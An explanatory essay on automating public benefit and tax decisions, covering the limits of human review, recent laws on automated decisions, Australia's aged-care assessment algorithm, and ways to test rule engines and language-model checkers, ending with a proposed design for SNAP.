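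Suppose a state's rule engine still treats the refugee father as eligible for food aid, so it puts the family's net income at $1,380 instead of $960. The reviewer has the family's file and the regulations, and she can change the figure. But $1,380 doesn't look wrong, and it would have been right under the old rules. She has to know that the rule on refugees has changed to catch the mistake, and that the father's status also affects how much of the rent counts to correct it.

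A trace would let her follow the calculation, but it lists only the rules that the engine applied. If the programmers left out the exception to the shelter cap for elderly people, the trace will show the cap and a correct subtraction. Even with every regulation on her desk, she will notice the omission only if she already knows about the exception.

The reviewer also needs time to check each step. At ten seconds a step, a case with 200 steps takes about 33 minutes. An official who signs off 300 decisions in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, which is enough for nine or ten steps.

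Some reviewers can spot a wrong decision without understanding much about how the system reached it, because they have their own way of knowing the right answer. A nurse who has just spent an hour with a man who can't stand up knows that five hours of help a week isn't enough. Nobody has a similar feel for the right shelter deduction. So reviewers most need to understand the system's output in tax and benefit calculations, where the rules also make it hardest to understand.

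### What the law asks of a reviewer

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) contain a test much like these three conditions. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyze it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A business with such a reviewer isn't legally using automated decision-making technology, so the rules' duties for that technology don't apply to it. Otherwise, the business must generally let people opt out of significant automated decisions or offer an appeal to a person who meets much the same test.

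These duties start on January 1, 2027, as the agency announced in *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). They cover businesses but not government agencies. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, worried in *CA Privacy Agency Goes DOGE on Data Regulations for AI and Algorithms* that companies would claim a human was in control when they only had someone "signing off on hundreds of automated decisions a day". That person would probably fail the test as adopted, because she couldn't analyze each case. But the business first judges whether she passes, and it has an obvious interest in finding that she does.

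The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which covers decisions from the same date, requires more of the reviewer. She must be trained, consider the primary evidence, and know the output's limitations and the main factors behind it. She must not "default to the system output". That is hard to verify, because a reviewer who agrees with the software 99 times in 100 may be deferring to it or checking a very good system. An employer could test this by occasionally giving her a decision it knows is wrong.

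Colorado offers this review to fewer people. A person can ask for it only after an adverse outcome, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The act covers decisions about eligibility for public benefits, but its duties fall on people and organizations "doing business in Colorado", so it's unclear whether a county benefits office has to comply. Only the attorney general can enforce these rights. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra post.

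Article 14 of the EU's AI Act puts the duty mainly on whoever builds the system. High-risk systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, must be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but the EU has since moved to postpone it to December 2027. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only executes rules written by people. A language model that decided food aid claims would therefore fall under Article 14, but a rule engine like Tennessee's probably wouldn't, even though it could cut off just as many families.

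British law treats a decision as automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, consulted on draft guidance about automated decisions until May 29, 2026. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon*, the regulator's report on recruitment had already found that many organizations that claimed to have human review did it inconsistently or superficially. As a result, applicants were getting automated decisions without knowing it.

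These tests require a reviewer to understand the software and to have looked at the evidence, but none expressly requires her to know the law that the software applied. That may be enough for a hiring decision, but a reviewer of the refugee family's claim could pass Colorado's test and still miss the error.

### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Ben Green, a scholar of algorithms in government, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also thought the policies do harm by making faulty systems look safe and letting agencies and vendors shift the blame to whoever signed the decision. He proposed that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works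 and then get public approval.

Evidence from Poland supports him. From 2014, Polish job centers used a computer questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but they did so in only 0.58 percent of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Clerks had little time, and some feared having to justify a change to their supervisors. Even if every change fixed a wrong decision, clerks would have corrected only about six decisions in every 1,000.

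Experimental results are more mixed. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605 and 904 participants in the first two and 1,345 civil servants in the third. Participants received advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that conflicted with it. In the first two experiments, they were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second, they were more likely to follow either kind of advice when it matched a stereotype about the person they were judging. The civil servants didn't show this pattern, but they took part shortly after a national scandal about discriminatory benefit decisions, which had probably made them careful.

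In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues had participants judge a series of criminal defendants with help from a supposed AI system that was sometimes wrong. Wrong advice lowered participants' accuracy, particularly when they saw it before forming their own view. This suggests an inexpensive safeguard, which is to hide the software's answer until the reviewer has recorded her own. But she must be able to reach an answer without the software, which is realistic for a question like "was the childcare necessary?" and much less so for a calculation with 200 steps.

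Real judges don't always defer to risk scores. In about 1,900 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, a trial randomized whether a judge saw a risk score before setting bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that seeing the score didn't improve the judge's accuracy, and that decisions based on the score alone would generally have been worse than the judge's own.

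The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to improve on both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower accuracy when the AI was better. This is a problem for anyone who supports automation with human review as the safeguard, because the argument for automation is to use software exactly where it outperforms officials. The finding should carry somewhat less weight here because few of the experiments involved law, and participants usually couldn't phone the claimant and ask, as a good caseworker would do first.

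### When review adds errors

Even a careful reviewer can make a good system worse. Suppose software decides 1,000 claims and gets 20 wrong. The reviewer corrects 6 of the 20, but she also wrongly overturns 2 percent of the 980 correct decisions, which is about 20. With the 14 errors she missed and the roughly 20 she introduced, the total rises from 20 to about 34.

The reviewer leaves 98 percent of correct decisions alone and mistakenly changes the other 2 percent. Because there are 49 correct decisions for every wrong one, she introduces more errors than she catches. The next table varies one factor at a time, with figures rounded to whole decisions.

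| Situation | Wrong before review | Corrected | Wrongly overturned | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20 | 6 | 20 | 34 |
| Reviewer overturns only 0.5% of correct decisions | 20 | 6 | 5 | 19 |
| Software gets 100 wrong, reviewer catches 30% | 100 | 30 | 18 | 88 |
| Reviewer sees only 100 doubtful cases, which include 15 of the errors | 20 | 5 | 2 | 17 |

To correct as many errors as she introduces in the original example, the reviewer would have to wrongly overturn no more than about 0.6 percent of the correct decisions, or catch practically all of the wrong ones. If her performance stays the same, review starts to help once the software gets more than about 6 percent of cases wrong. So an agency that replaces a poor system with a good one may also need to change how it reviews decisions. Sending her only the doubtful cases is probably the most practical fix,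 if someone can identify them.

An error count also treats all errors as equal. Suppose the reviewer may only overturn refusals, and all 20 of the software's errors were wrongful refusals. After her review, 14 families are wrongly refused instead of 20, and the errors she introduces cost the agency money but don't leave anyone without food. A legislature could reasonably prefer that result even if the total number of errors rose.

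### Australia's aged-care algorithm

Australian aged-care assessors meet the person being assessed and often have a firm view of the right result, but they can't change the result the system produces.

Support at Home, a government program that pays for care so that older people can stay in their homes, began on November 1, 2025. An assessor records a person's condition in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). One algorithm sets the level of funding, and another sets the person's priority in the queue. The Australian National Audit Office's page *Aged care single assessment system* describes the funding algorithm as "rules-based", so it is closer to a rule engine than to a language model.

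Before its 2024–25 budget, the government decided to remove the assessors' power to override the tool, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. HelloCare (2026) reports that the assessors had expected to keep that power. Lynda Henderson, a consultant who helped design the tool as a member of an expert group, called the result a fundamental betrayal of the group's intentions.

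Complaints soon followed. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that many people who asked to be reassessed because their health had declined received a lower level of support. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) reported that one family complained to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, that their mother faced a ten- to eleven-month wait despite having a progressive neurological disease.

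The tool combines 11 measures, each validated separately, and Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman* points out that their errors compound. If each measure were right 97 percent of the time and errors were independent, all 11 would be right for about 72 percent of people. But fewer than 28 percent of results would be wrong, because many of those errors wouldn't change anyone's funding.

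Sam Rae, the aged care minister, defended the tool in Parliament in February 2026. *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (Egan, 2026) quotes him as saying that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input" and relies on what assessors document first. That is accurate but incomplete, and it reduces the assessor's role to supplying data. At a Senate inquiry, the independent senator David Pocock asked officials what the point of the assessors was if they couldn't override the tool.

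The inquiry also heard that the department had received 834 requests for internal review since November. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that requests had risen nearly sixfold. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, so if it kept up that pace, about 1 percent of the people it assessed asked for a review. This rate is a poor measure of how many results were wrong, since some people complain about correct results and many frail people never complain about wrong ones.

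By early July 2026, the Senate had passed a bill to restore the override, sponsored by Pocock, the Greens and the conservative Coalition and opposed by the government. The bill would let assessors overturn a result if they believed the tool had underestimated a person's needs or priority, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. The lower house had not passed it when iTnews reported in July. Rae promised a government mechanism instead, according to Egan (2026) in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*.

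#### The Ombudsman's report

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his findings on October 26, 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that he found the department had run the system unreasonably and that he called the tool a "technological black box". The department had cited 22,000 live trials from 2023, but these involved an earlier version of the tool and earlier legislation. It had also failed to carry out two recommendations from the Robodebt inquiry, one on explaining automated decisions and one on auditing them. The department published information about the funding algorithm on October 6, but Anderson thought it unclear whether outside experts could use this to reproduce a person's result.

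According to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, he also wrote that the department had not understood, and might still not understand, "key components of the legal framework it created". This is unusually direct evidence for the worry that law can become too complex for anyone to grasp as a whole. The framework is new, the department that runs it also wrote it, and the algorithm is made of rules that people chose.

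Anderson recommended a law letting officials replace a result that was clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for referring complex cases. The government expects a review process for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027 and has commissioned an independent review of the algorithms, due in the first half of that year. In November a Senate committee's interim report also called for an override, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026).

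The case for some kind of override seems strong. An assessor who has met a woman with a progressive disease can recognize an absurd wait without knowing how the algorithm produced it, but current law doesn't let the assessor override it. Still, nobody has shown that overrides would make the system more accurate overall. The Ombudsman didn't test whether the results were clinically right or estimate how many people got a wrong one. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair* reports that his investigation also found the department hadn't checked whether all assessors had the clinical qualifications they needed, which makes it riskier to assume that an assessor knows better than the algorithm.

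The department argues for standardization because funding is limited and it wants people with the same needs to get the same support wherever they live. If one assessor often moves her clients up the queue and another rarely does, the second assessor's clients wait longer because of who visited them. The Senate's bill would tend to make this worse because it would allow changes in only one direction. Requiring assessors to record their reasons for each override, and having someone compare override rates between assessors, would deal with much of the problem while still letting an assessor help the woman she is assessing.

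### Automating a state of mind

While the Senate was voting to restore human judgement in aged care, the government was proposing to automate more of that judgement in disability support. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support that is "reasonable and necessary", a very open-textured legal test. iTnews reports that a 2026 bill to reform the scheme would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations", which the bill's explanatory memorandum defines to include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind.

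The last phrase addresses a legal difficulty. Australian statutes often let an official use a power only if she is "satisfied" of something. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a federal appeal court held that a computer-generated letter from the tax office wasn't a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. A legislature can get around this by declaring that the computer's output counts as the required state of mind.

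That would make the output legally valid without adding any judgement to it. A programmer would still have to define "necessary" for a rule engine, and a language model's stated reasons might not be the ones that produced its answer. Ed Santow, a former Australian human rights commissioner, warned that the bill would make automated NDIS decisions harder to review. If he is right, the bill would remove human reviewers from the kind of question they are best at.

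### Missing facts and hidden patterns

A reviewer helps most when she brings something to the case that the software lacked. If a mother's receipt is missing the childcare provider's registration number, a reviewer can phone her and get it. If an agency demands repayment from a man who would have to stop heating his home to pay, she can see the hardship and, where the law allows, reduce the debt or spread out the payments. She can also hear why a parent needed an extra hour of childcare to travel to work, and decide whether that hour counts as "necessary". She can do all of this without recalculating anything or understanding more of the framework than the rule in question.

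This suggests that a reviewer would do better to look at the facts before the software runs, and at the open-textured questions it can't settle, than to check its answer at the end, as is usual. She would need to check the arithmetic only when something looks wrong. Claimants can help her find cases where something looks wrong, but only if they know that software was involved. According to iTnews, research published by Australia's information commissioner in January 2026 found that only four of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions disclosed on their websites that they did so.

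Some faults don't show in a single file, however well the reviewer does her work. Suppose a care tool tends to underestimate the needs of people with Parkinson's disease, whose symptoms vary from day to day, and puts one in four of them a level too low. A region has 100 assessors who each see three such people a year. On average, an assessor sees fewer than one of these wrong results a year, and because it is only one level too low, she will probably attribute it to a borderline score. Someone who reviewed all 300 files together would find about 75 people on too little support, and nearly all the errors would be in the same direction.

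Appeals have the same limitation when officials decide them one at a time, as they did for home care in Arkansas. According to SocialMag, Anderson also criticized the Australian department for using complaints too little to detect faults in the tool. Officials handled the 834 requests for review as separate disputes. Sorting them by diagnosis and by the question on which the assessor and the tool disagreed might have shown which part of the algorithm was going wrong.

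## Checking a rule system without understanding all of it

An agency can have good reason to trust a rule system that nobody there fully understands, but it needs several kinds of checks, because each kind misses errors that another would catch. A lawyer who compares the code with a regulation may spot an income limit that the regulation doesn't contain, but still not know how often the system pays the wrong amount. A random sample of payments would show roughly how often that happens, but would probably miss a fault that affects 20 families in a million.

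### Legal sign-off, one section at a time

The obvious check is for a lawyer to approve the code for each section of the law, as Merigoux and colleagues intended for Catala. The lawyer needs to trace each rule in the code back to the law, because programmers may have made some up. For example, according to *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024), Colorado's benefits system asked people applying for food aid whether they were "beggars", a word that appears in no legal text. The lawyer also needs to check that programmers haven't left out any of the law's rules.

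Escher and colleagues also ran an experiment that should make agencies cautious about relying on a lawyer's involvement. They had fifteen teams turn an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code into a tool that would tell members of the public how the law applied to them. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. Even the teams with a law student mostly produced tools that gave incorrect advice and made the law look harsher than it is, and the participants didn't notice these errors. However, building a tool in a short session is different from reviewing finished code, and an experienced bankruptcy lawyer with a week to do the work might do much better.

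Approval by section also misses errors in how sections work together. One lawyer could correctly approve the code for the refugee father's income, and another the code for the shelter deduction, while the program counted three quarters of his earnings but deducted all of his rent. The program would then calculate the family's net income as $660 instead of $960. An agency can reduce this risk by making a named lawyer responsible for each cross-reference as well as each section.

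### Two encodings of the same law

Two teams can also encode all the rules for the benefit separately and run the same cases through both programs. If the results differ, at least one program is wrong, and a lawyer can usually work out which by looking at that one case. Since nobody has to know the right answers in advance, the agency can compare the programs' results for a million invented households overnight.

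The value of comparing the programs' answers depends on whether the teams make the same mistakes. Suppose each program gets 2 percent of cases wrong. If the errors are independent, both programs will be wrong in only 0.04 percent of cases, or 400 in a million, and the comparison will still catch some of these because the two wrong answers differ. If half of each program's errors come from a misreading that both teams share, the programs will agree on a wrong answer in at least 1 percent of cases, or 10,000 in a million.

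Separate teams seem fairly likely to misread a law in the same way. The bankruptcy teams worked separately, yet their tools tended to err in the same direction. An agency can keep the teams' errors independent by having each team work directly from the statute, because a common specification could put one mistake into both programs. The agency should also keep the teams from consulting the same adviser. It should avoid the kind of monitoring that brought two teams in Bangladesh into close agreement on Australian copyright law, since that would make their errors less independent.

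The comparison can also detect only errors that the test cases trigger. The Catala team's tests missed the French simulator's mistake about overseas families, which a few suitable test families would have exposed.

### Testing when nobody knows the right answer

Software testers normally compare a program's output with an answer they know to be right. In tax law, working out that answer for even one invented taxpayer can take an accountant and a lawyer. Testers call this difficulty the oracle problem. Metamorphic testing avoids it by comparing the program's outputs for two related cases. For example, the law gives blind people a larger deduction, so a blind taxpayer should never owe more than a sighted one who is identical in every other way. If the program calculates a higher tax for the blind taxpayer, testers know it has a bug even if they don't know what either person owes.

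In *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (2022), Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues worked with legal and tax experts to write 16 such relations, on disability, tax credits and deductions. They used these relations to test four annual versions of OpenTaxSolver, a free program for US tax returns. For a typical relation, their tool could generate and check about 36,000 cases in 15 minutes.

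The 2018 and 2019 versions of the program passed every test, but the 2020 version failed several. In each of about 18,000 tests, it let married couples with incomes above the legal limit benefit from the earned income tax credit, which is meant for low-paid workers. It also gave the credit to most of the married people who filed separate returns, although they weren't eligible that year. The rules for 2021 allowed them to claim it, so the next version passed the updated test even though no one had fixed the bug.

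Checking these relations finds wrong patterns but can miss wrong amounts. For example, a program that ignored blindness would satisfy the rule that a blind taxpayer must never owe more than an otherwise identical sighted one. The tester could require the blind taxpayer to owe less, but that test would wrongly flag cases where neither taxpayer owes anything.

*An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2025) gives a more serious example. A single taxpayer pays 10 percent on the first $11,600 of taxable income and 12 percent on the next part, so the tax on $20,000 is $2,168. A faulty program that charges a flat 12 percent would calculate $2,400, but it would still pass a test that checks whether people with higher incomes pay more tax.

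Comparing rates of change across three or more taxpayers can reveal that a tax program wrongly applies one flat rate. In an earlier year's rules, the rate for single people rose from 12 to 22 percent at $40,525 of taxable income. Between $35,000 and $40,525, tax should rise by 12 cents for each extra dollar. Between $35,000 and $48,000, it should rise by an average of about 17.8 cents, because part of that range falls in the higher bracket. A flat-rate program fails the test because it gives the same figure for both ranges.

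A program that added $100 to everybody's bill would pass even this test, since the differences between taxpayers would all be correct. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues also had a language model propose the test cases and checked only some of them by hand, so they could have missed a badly chosen test. Still, the method checks a lot with little effort. Later researchers have written relations for dozens of tax requirements, according to *Metamorphic Debugging for Accountable Software* (2024).

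SNAP would suit this kind of testing. When a household member becomes ineligible and the state divides his income, the share of his rent that counts should fall by the same proportion as the share of his earnings. The program that deducted all of the refugee father's rent would fail this test. Another relation could cover the shelter cap. If a household's excess shelter costs are above the cap, its net income should drop when one member reaches the age at which SNAP treats people as elderly. But no relation of this kind would reveal that a program still used the old rule on refugees, because the program would make the same mistake for every refugee.

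### What automated proof leaves to people

Automated checks can find contradictions and gaps in an encoding without any test answers, and Goutagny and colleagues measured how reliably CUTECat does so. They introduced 20 faults into the French housing-benefit program by removing exceptions, duplicating them or reversing conditions. CUTECat found all 20, in about half a second each on average. However, the researchers planted only faults that create a gap or a conflict, the kinds the tool is built to detect. It would not have detected a wrong amount in euros.

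CUTECat also found one real conflict in the housing-benefit rules. Some rules apply to people who rent a single bedroom and others to people who share a home, so a person who shares a rented bedroom falls under both. Denis Merigoux had already found this conflict by hand and asked the French authorities about it. They thought such a case was unlikely and didn't say which rule should prevail. A proof can therefore show an agency exactly which question it hasn't answered, but the program can't pay that person correctly until someone answers it.

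### Random samples and rare faults

Of these checks, only reviewing a random sample of real decisions measures how often families get the wrong amount. It can pick up bad data as well as bad code, and reviewers don't need to know in advance what might be wrong. But it works poorly for rare faults.

If a system gets a fraction p of its cases wrong, the chance that a random sample of n cases contains no errors is (1 − p)^n. With an error rate of 0.1 percent and a sample of 3,000, that chance is 0.999^3000, or about 5 percent. So if reviewers check 3,000 random cases and find no errors, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 0.1 percent. In a program with a million households, that still allows up to about 1,000 wrong results.

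If an interaction between two rules produces the wrong amount in one case in 50,000, it affects 20 of the million households. There is about a 94 percent chance that the sample of 3,000 includes none of them.

| Random cases checked, with no errors found | Error rate is probably below | Wrong results still possible in a million | Chance of missing a fault that affects 1 case in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
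| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 94% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 55% |
| 150,000 | 0.002% | 20 | 5% |

If the same fault affected one household in 50,000 nationwide, the states' yearly reviews of about 50,000 SNAP files would miss it about 37 percent of the time. If one affected file turned up, the reviewer would probably record it as an isolated mistake.

The figures also assume that reviewers recognize every error they see. If they catch only 80 percent of errors, finding none in a sample of 3,000 puts the error rate below about 0.125 percent instead of 0.1 percent. If they rely on a manual with the same legal mistake as the software, they will approve that mistake every time. Reviewers who accepted income averaging, for example, would have found nothing wrong with most Robodebt bills.

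#### Looking in the right place

Targeted tests can find rare faults with far fewer cases than random sampling. Suppose a fault affects only households that have an ineligible immigrant, an elderly member and shelter costs above the cap. One household in 5,000 fits this description, and the fault gives one in ten of these the wrong amount, so it affects one household in 50,000 overall. To have a 95 percent chance of including an affected household, the agency would need to sample about 150,000 cases at random from all households, but only 29 from households of this type.

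The US National Taxpayer Advocate tested tax software for the 2005 tax year with just four invented taxpayers, some of whom qualified for special relief after Hurricane Katrina. Several programs included no questions about that relief, according to Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues. A random sample of American taxpayers would have included few hurricane victims, but the investigators knew that the relief was new and programmers might have overlooked it.

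An agency won't always know which combinations of conditions to test, but a computer can list every combination of three. Forty yes-or-no conditions form 9,880 groups of three, and each group has eight possible settings, which makes 79,040 combinations. Each invented household sets all forty conditions and so covers 9,880 of these combinations, and a few dozen well-chosen households can cover them all. If a fault needs only three particular conditions to appear, at least one of these households will trigger it.

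Someone then has to notice that the result is wrong. The agency could work out a few dozen answers by hand. For larger sets of cases, it can run both encodings and have lawyers review only the cases where the results differ. The combinations still won't cover a fault that needs five conditions at once, or one that appears only at a particular income, so testers should also try amounts just above and below every threshold.

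### Appeals as evidence about the system

Appeals can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, because the people affected know their own circumstances. To find these faults, an agency could record which step of the trace the officer changed in each appeal. It could also compare the number of appeals from each group with the number it expects.

For example, suppose one household in 200 normally appeals. Among 4,000 households with an ineligible member, the agency would expect about 20 appeals. If it gets 80, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. These households might have found a good legal aid office, but if 60 of the 80 appeals dispute the same step, the agency should examine the code for that step straight away.

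When an appeal exposes a coding error, the agency should correct the rule, rerun its past cases and pay everyone else who lost money. If the agency has stored the facts of those cases and uses a rule engine, finding these people takes mostly computer time.

Appeals are a poor way to estimate how many decisions are wrong, because families who receive too much seldom appeal, and those who receive slightly too little may not realize it. Escher and colleagues add that legal software rarely includes a way to appeal, and that people have died while waiting for an agency to restore health care that an automated system had cut off. A low number of appeals is therefore reassuring only if people can tell how the agency reached its decision and can challenge it easily.

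### AI systems as checkers

Language models are cheap enough to check every case, and they can find some problems that they miss when they decide the case themselves. In *Solving Versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) inserted contradictory facts into 91 invented tax cases to make 108 defective ones. In one case, Alice and Bob were married and filed separate returns, but an added sentence said that they filed jointly. GPT-5 mini calculated Alice's tax as $6,621, the right answer for the original case, without flagging a problem. When asked in a separate request whether the facts were consistent, it identified the contradiction.

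Of the six models tested, the four most accurate returned the original answer in 63 to 76 percent of the contradictory cases when calculating the tax. When used as checkers, they flagged 75 to 83 percent of those cases. Sadowski and Chudziak then blocked any answer for which the checker reported a contradiction. This reduced the share of contradictory cases that got the original answer to between 11 and 15 percent, and lowered accuracy on sound cases by at most about five percentage points. Calculating the tax three times and looking for disagreement caught only 11 to 35 percent of the contradictory cases.

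This is a good result for one extra request per case, but the checker was reliable only for a narrow kind of problem. It flagged missing information in about 80 percent of cases whose facts were sound, so an agency that acted on those warnings would send most of its cases to a person. It caught at least 95 percent of conflicts over filing status but only 30 to 59 percent of those over dependents, partly because a couple can have a child who isn't legally a dependent. It also checked only the facts of a case, so it could confirm that the father's papers are consistent without checking whether the program applies the right rule to refugees.

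#### Weaker judges and shared errors

A checker doesn't always have to be as capable as the system it checks. In a field called scalable oversight, AI safety researchers study how weaker judges (people or smaller models) could supervise stronger models. In one proposal, called debate, two strong models argue for different answers and the weaker judge decides between them. This looks promising for law with long chains of exceptions. A caseworker might never find an exception forty sections away, but she can read it once one of the models cites it. The method fails if both models overlook the exception. It is also less convincing for disputes over a word like "necessary", where the judge may prefer the more fluent argument.

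The larger risk is that the checker makes the same mistakes as the system. Suppose a model gets 4 percent of cases wrong and a checker catches 80 percent of those errors, leaving 0.8 percent of cases wrong. If the checker is a copy of the model and catches only 30 percent of the errors, 2.8 percent of cases remain wrong. Sadowski and Chudziak acknowledge that their checkers could share the solvers' blind spots, because each model checked its own answers. A model from another company may help, but it can still make the same mistakes, as happened with New York's tax credit.

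If an agency uses one AI system to check another, it also has to check the checker, and a third system added to do that would need checking too. The agency can instead test the checker on errors that officials plant. If officials introduce errors into 200 correct decisions and the checker finds 150 of them, it catches about 75 percent of errors like those. Officials can measure this without understanding how the checker works. Both the tax study and the CUTECat study used this approach.

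Officials can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, though they can widen the range by using real mistakes from past appeals and audits. They also have to repeat the measurement whenever the checker changes, and Simpson and colleagues found that this can happen without notice.

### Maps of the law

Other tools help people find the provisions they need to check. RAND, an American research organization, built its Tax Code Analysis Tool to show which sections of the tax code refer to a given section and which deal with a given topic. According to Price and colleagues, it can also estimate how complex the code is for a particular kind of taxpayer and link provisions to tax agency data on how much money is involved. A lawyer reviewing an amendment could use it to list the sections that might be affected and choose test cases from them. But RAND doesn't say in its description how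 often the tool misses a connection, so an empty result doesn't prove that no connection exists.

STARA, a statutory research tool from Stanford, breaks a legal code into provisions, attaches the definitions and cross-references that each one depends on, and has a language model decide which provisions answer a question. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested its accuracy on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in the 50 US states, comparing its answers with a survey that takes US Department of Labor attorneys more than six months to compile.

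| Tool | Accuracy against the attorneys' survey |
|---|---|
| STARA | 83% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% |

The researchers read the statutes and found that 135 of STARA's 181 apparent false alarms were real provisions that the attorneys had missed. Correcting the survey raised STARA's accuracy to 92 percent. Some of the researchers had helped develop STARA, and they didn't correct all of the other tools' scores in the same way. But in a smaller check of three questions, only 5 of Westlaw AI's 47 apparent false alarms were real, so a full correction would probably not have closed the gap with STARA.

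One question was whether a state can recover overpaid food aid by deducting it from the recipient's unemployment benefits. The attorneys missed that West Virginia can do this. STARA found the West Virginia provision, but wrongly reported that Michigan can do the same, when Michigan's law only lets agencies share information. An official who checks only the rules for food aid could easily overlook a provision like West Virginia's.

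The survey is also a reason for caution about legal sign-off. Specialist attorneys, working for months in their own field, missed nine provisions in Michigan alone, out of 31 questions about that state. STARA missed 69 provisions that the attorneys had listed, often because a keyword filter had removed them before they reached the language model. It also searched only statutes, so it missed rules that some states had put in regulations or official guidance. That would be a serious limitation for SNAP, where so much of the law is in regulations and state manuals. It is probably best to have the tool and the lawyers search separately and then compare their lists.

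### A design for the refugee family's benefit

Suppose a state with a million SNAP households wants to automate most of its decisions, including the one about the refugee family. Under the design below, a language model reads the family's documents, a caseworker answers the open-textured questions, and a rule engine calculates the benefit.

#### Approval and testing

A named lawyer approves the code for each section, and another approves each cross-reference, such as the one from the income rules to the rules on immigrants. A mapping tool helps them look for connections they have missed. If two provisions conflict, the state asks the US Department of Agriculture, which runs the program nationally, instead of letting the programmers choose between them. The state then publishes the answer. Each approval expires when the section or anything it refers to changes.

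A second team encodes the benefit without seeing the first team's work. The state runs both programs on households that cover every combination of three conditions and on amounts around every threshold, and checks them against a set of metamorphic relations. It also keeps a permanent collection of cases that lawyers worked out by hand. The refugee family belongs in this collection, with a net income of $1,380 if the father is eligible and $960 if he isn't. A second version of their case, with the application still pending when the rule on refugees changed, tests whether the programs apply the right rule to each month.

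These tests would catch most of the errors described so far, but both teams could still misread the law in the same way, and testing would not have made Robodebt lawful. Before launch, a lawyer from outside the agency should therefore publish an opinion on the legal basis for every shortcut in the program, such as an average or an assumption about missing data.

#### Which cases go to a person

A caseworker takes over when the two programs disagree, the documents contradict each other, a needed fact is missing, or the result depends on an unresolved conflict. She also decides whether childcare was "necessary" and handles any case where the family asks for a person.

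In the refugee family's case, the father's old papers might list him as a refugee while a newer document shows that he has become a lawful permanent resident. A checker flags the conflict, and the caseworker phones him to establish his status. She records it, and the engine calculates how it affects the household's income, rent and size.

#### What the state publishes

The state publishes the code beside the text of each rule, along with its interpretations, test cases, known conflicts and error rates for different kinds of household. *Computing can help fix red tape*, a blog post about an article in *Communications of the ACM*, proposes publishing machine-readable rules alongside legal text. It also says that computer analysis can't make a decision legitimate by itself. For SNAP, this means that the regulation prevails if the code differs from it, and a family can rely on the regulation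 in an appeal.

A public version of the calculator lets families and their lawyers change the facts and see how the result changes. It also lets more people check for errors. A legal aid office that handles hundreds of mixed-status families might well notice an error that both encoding teams made.

#### When automation stops

The state needs to decide in advance when it will stop automating decisions, because officials who have spent years on a system will be tempted to explain each problem away. Suppose it accepts an error rate of 1 percent. Every quarter, reviewers check 300 random cases from each of ten groups, such as households with an ineligible member. At that rate, they would expect about three errors in each group. If they find eight or more, the state stops automating decisions for that group.

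With a true error rate of 1 percent, a group would reach eight errors about once in 80 checks, so the state would have a false alarm about every two years. If the true rate rose to 4 percent, a single check would trigger the stop about nine times in ten.

| Event | What stops | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The law changes before lawyers approve new code | Decisions on households the change could affect | Caseworkers decide these cases |
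| The two programs disagree on a real case | That decision | A caseworker decides, and a lawyer finds the cause |
| Reviewers find eight or more errors in a group's sample | Decisions on that group | The agency looks for a common cause |
| Anyone confirms a coding error | Decisions that use the faulty rule | The agency reruns past cases and pays what it owes |

An official outside the automation project should have the power to order a stop without first proving what went wrong. During a stop, families already receiving food aid keep their current benefit until a person decides their case, which will mean some overpayments. The state also has to keep enough trained caseworkers to take over, because it can't really stop the system without them.

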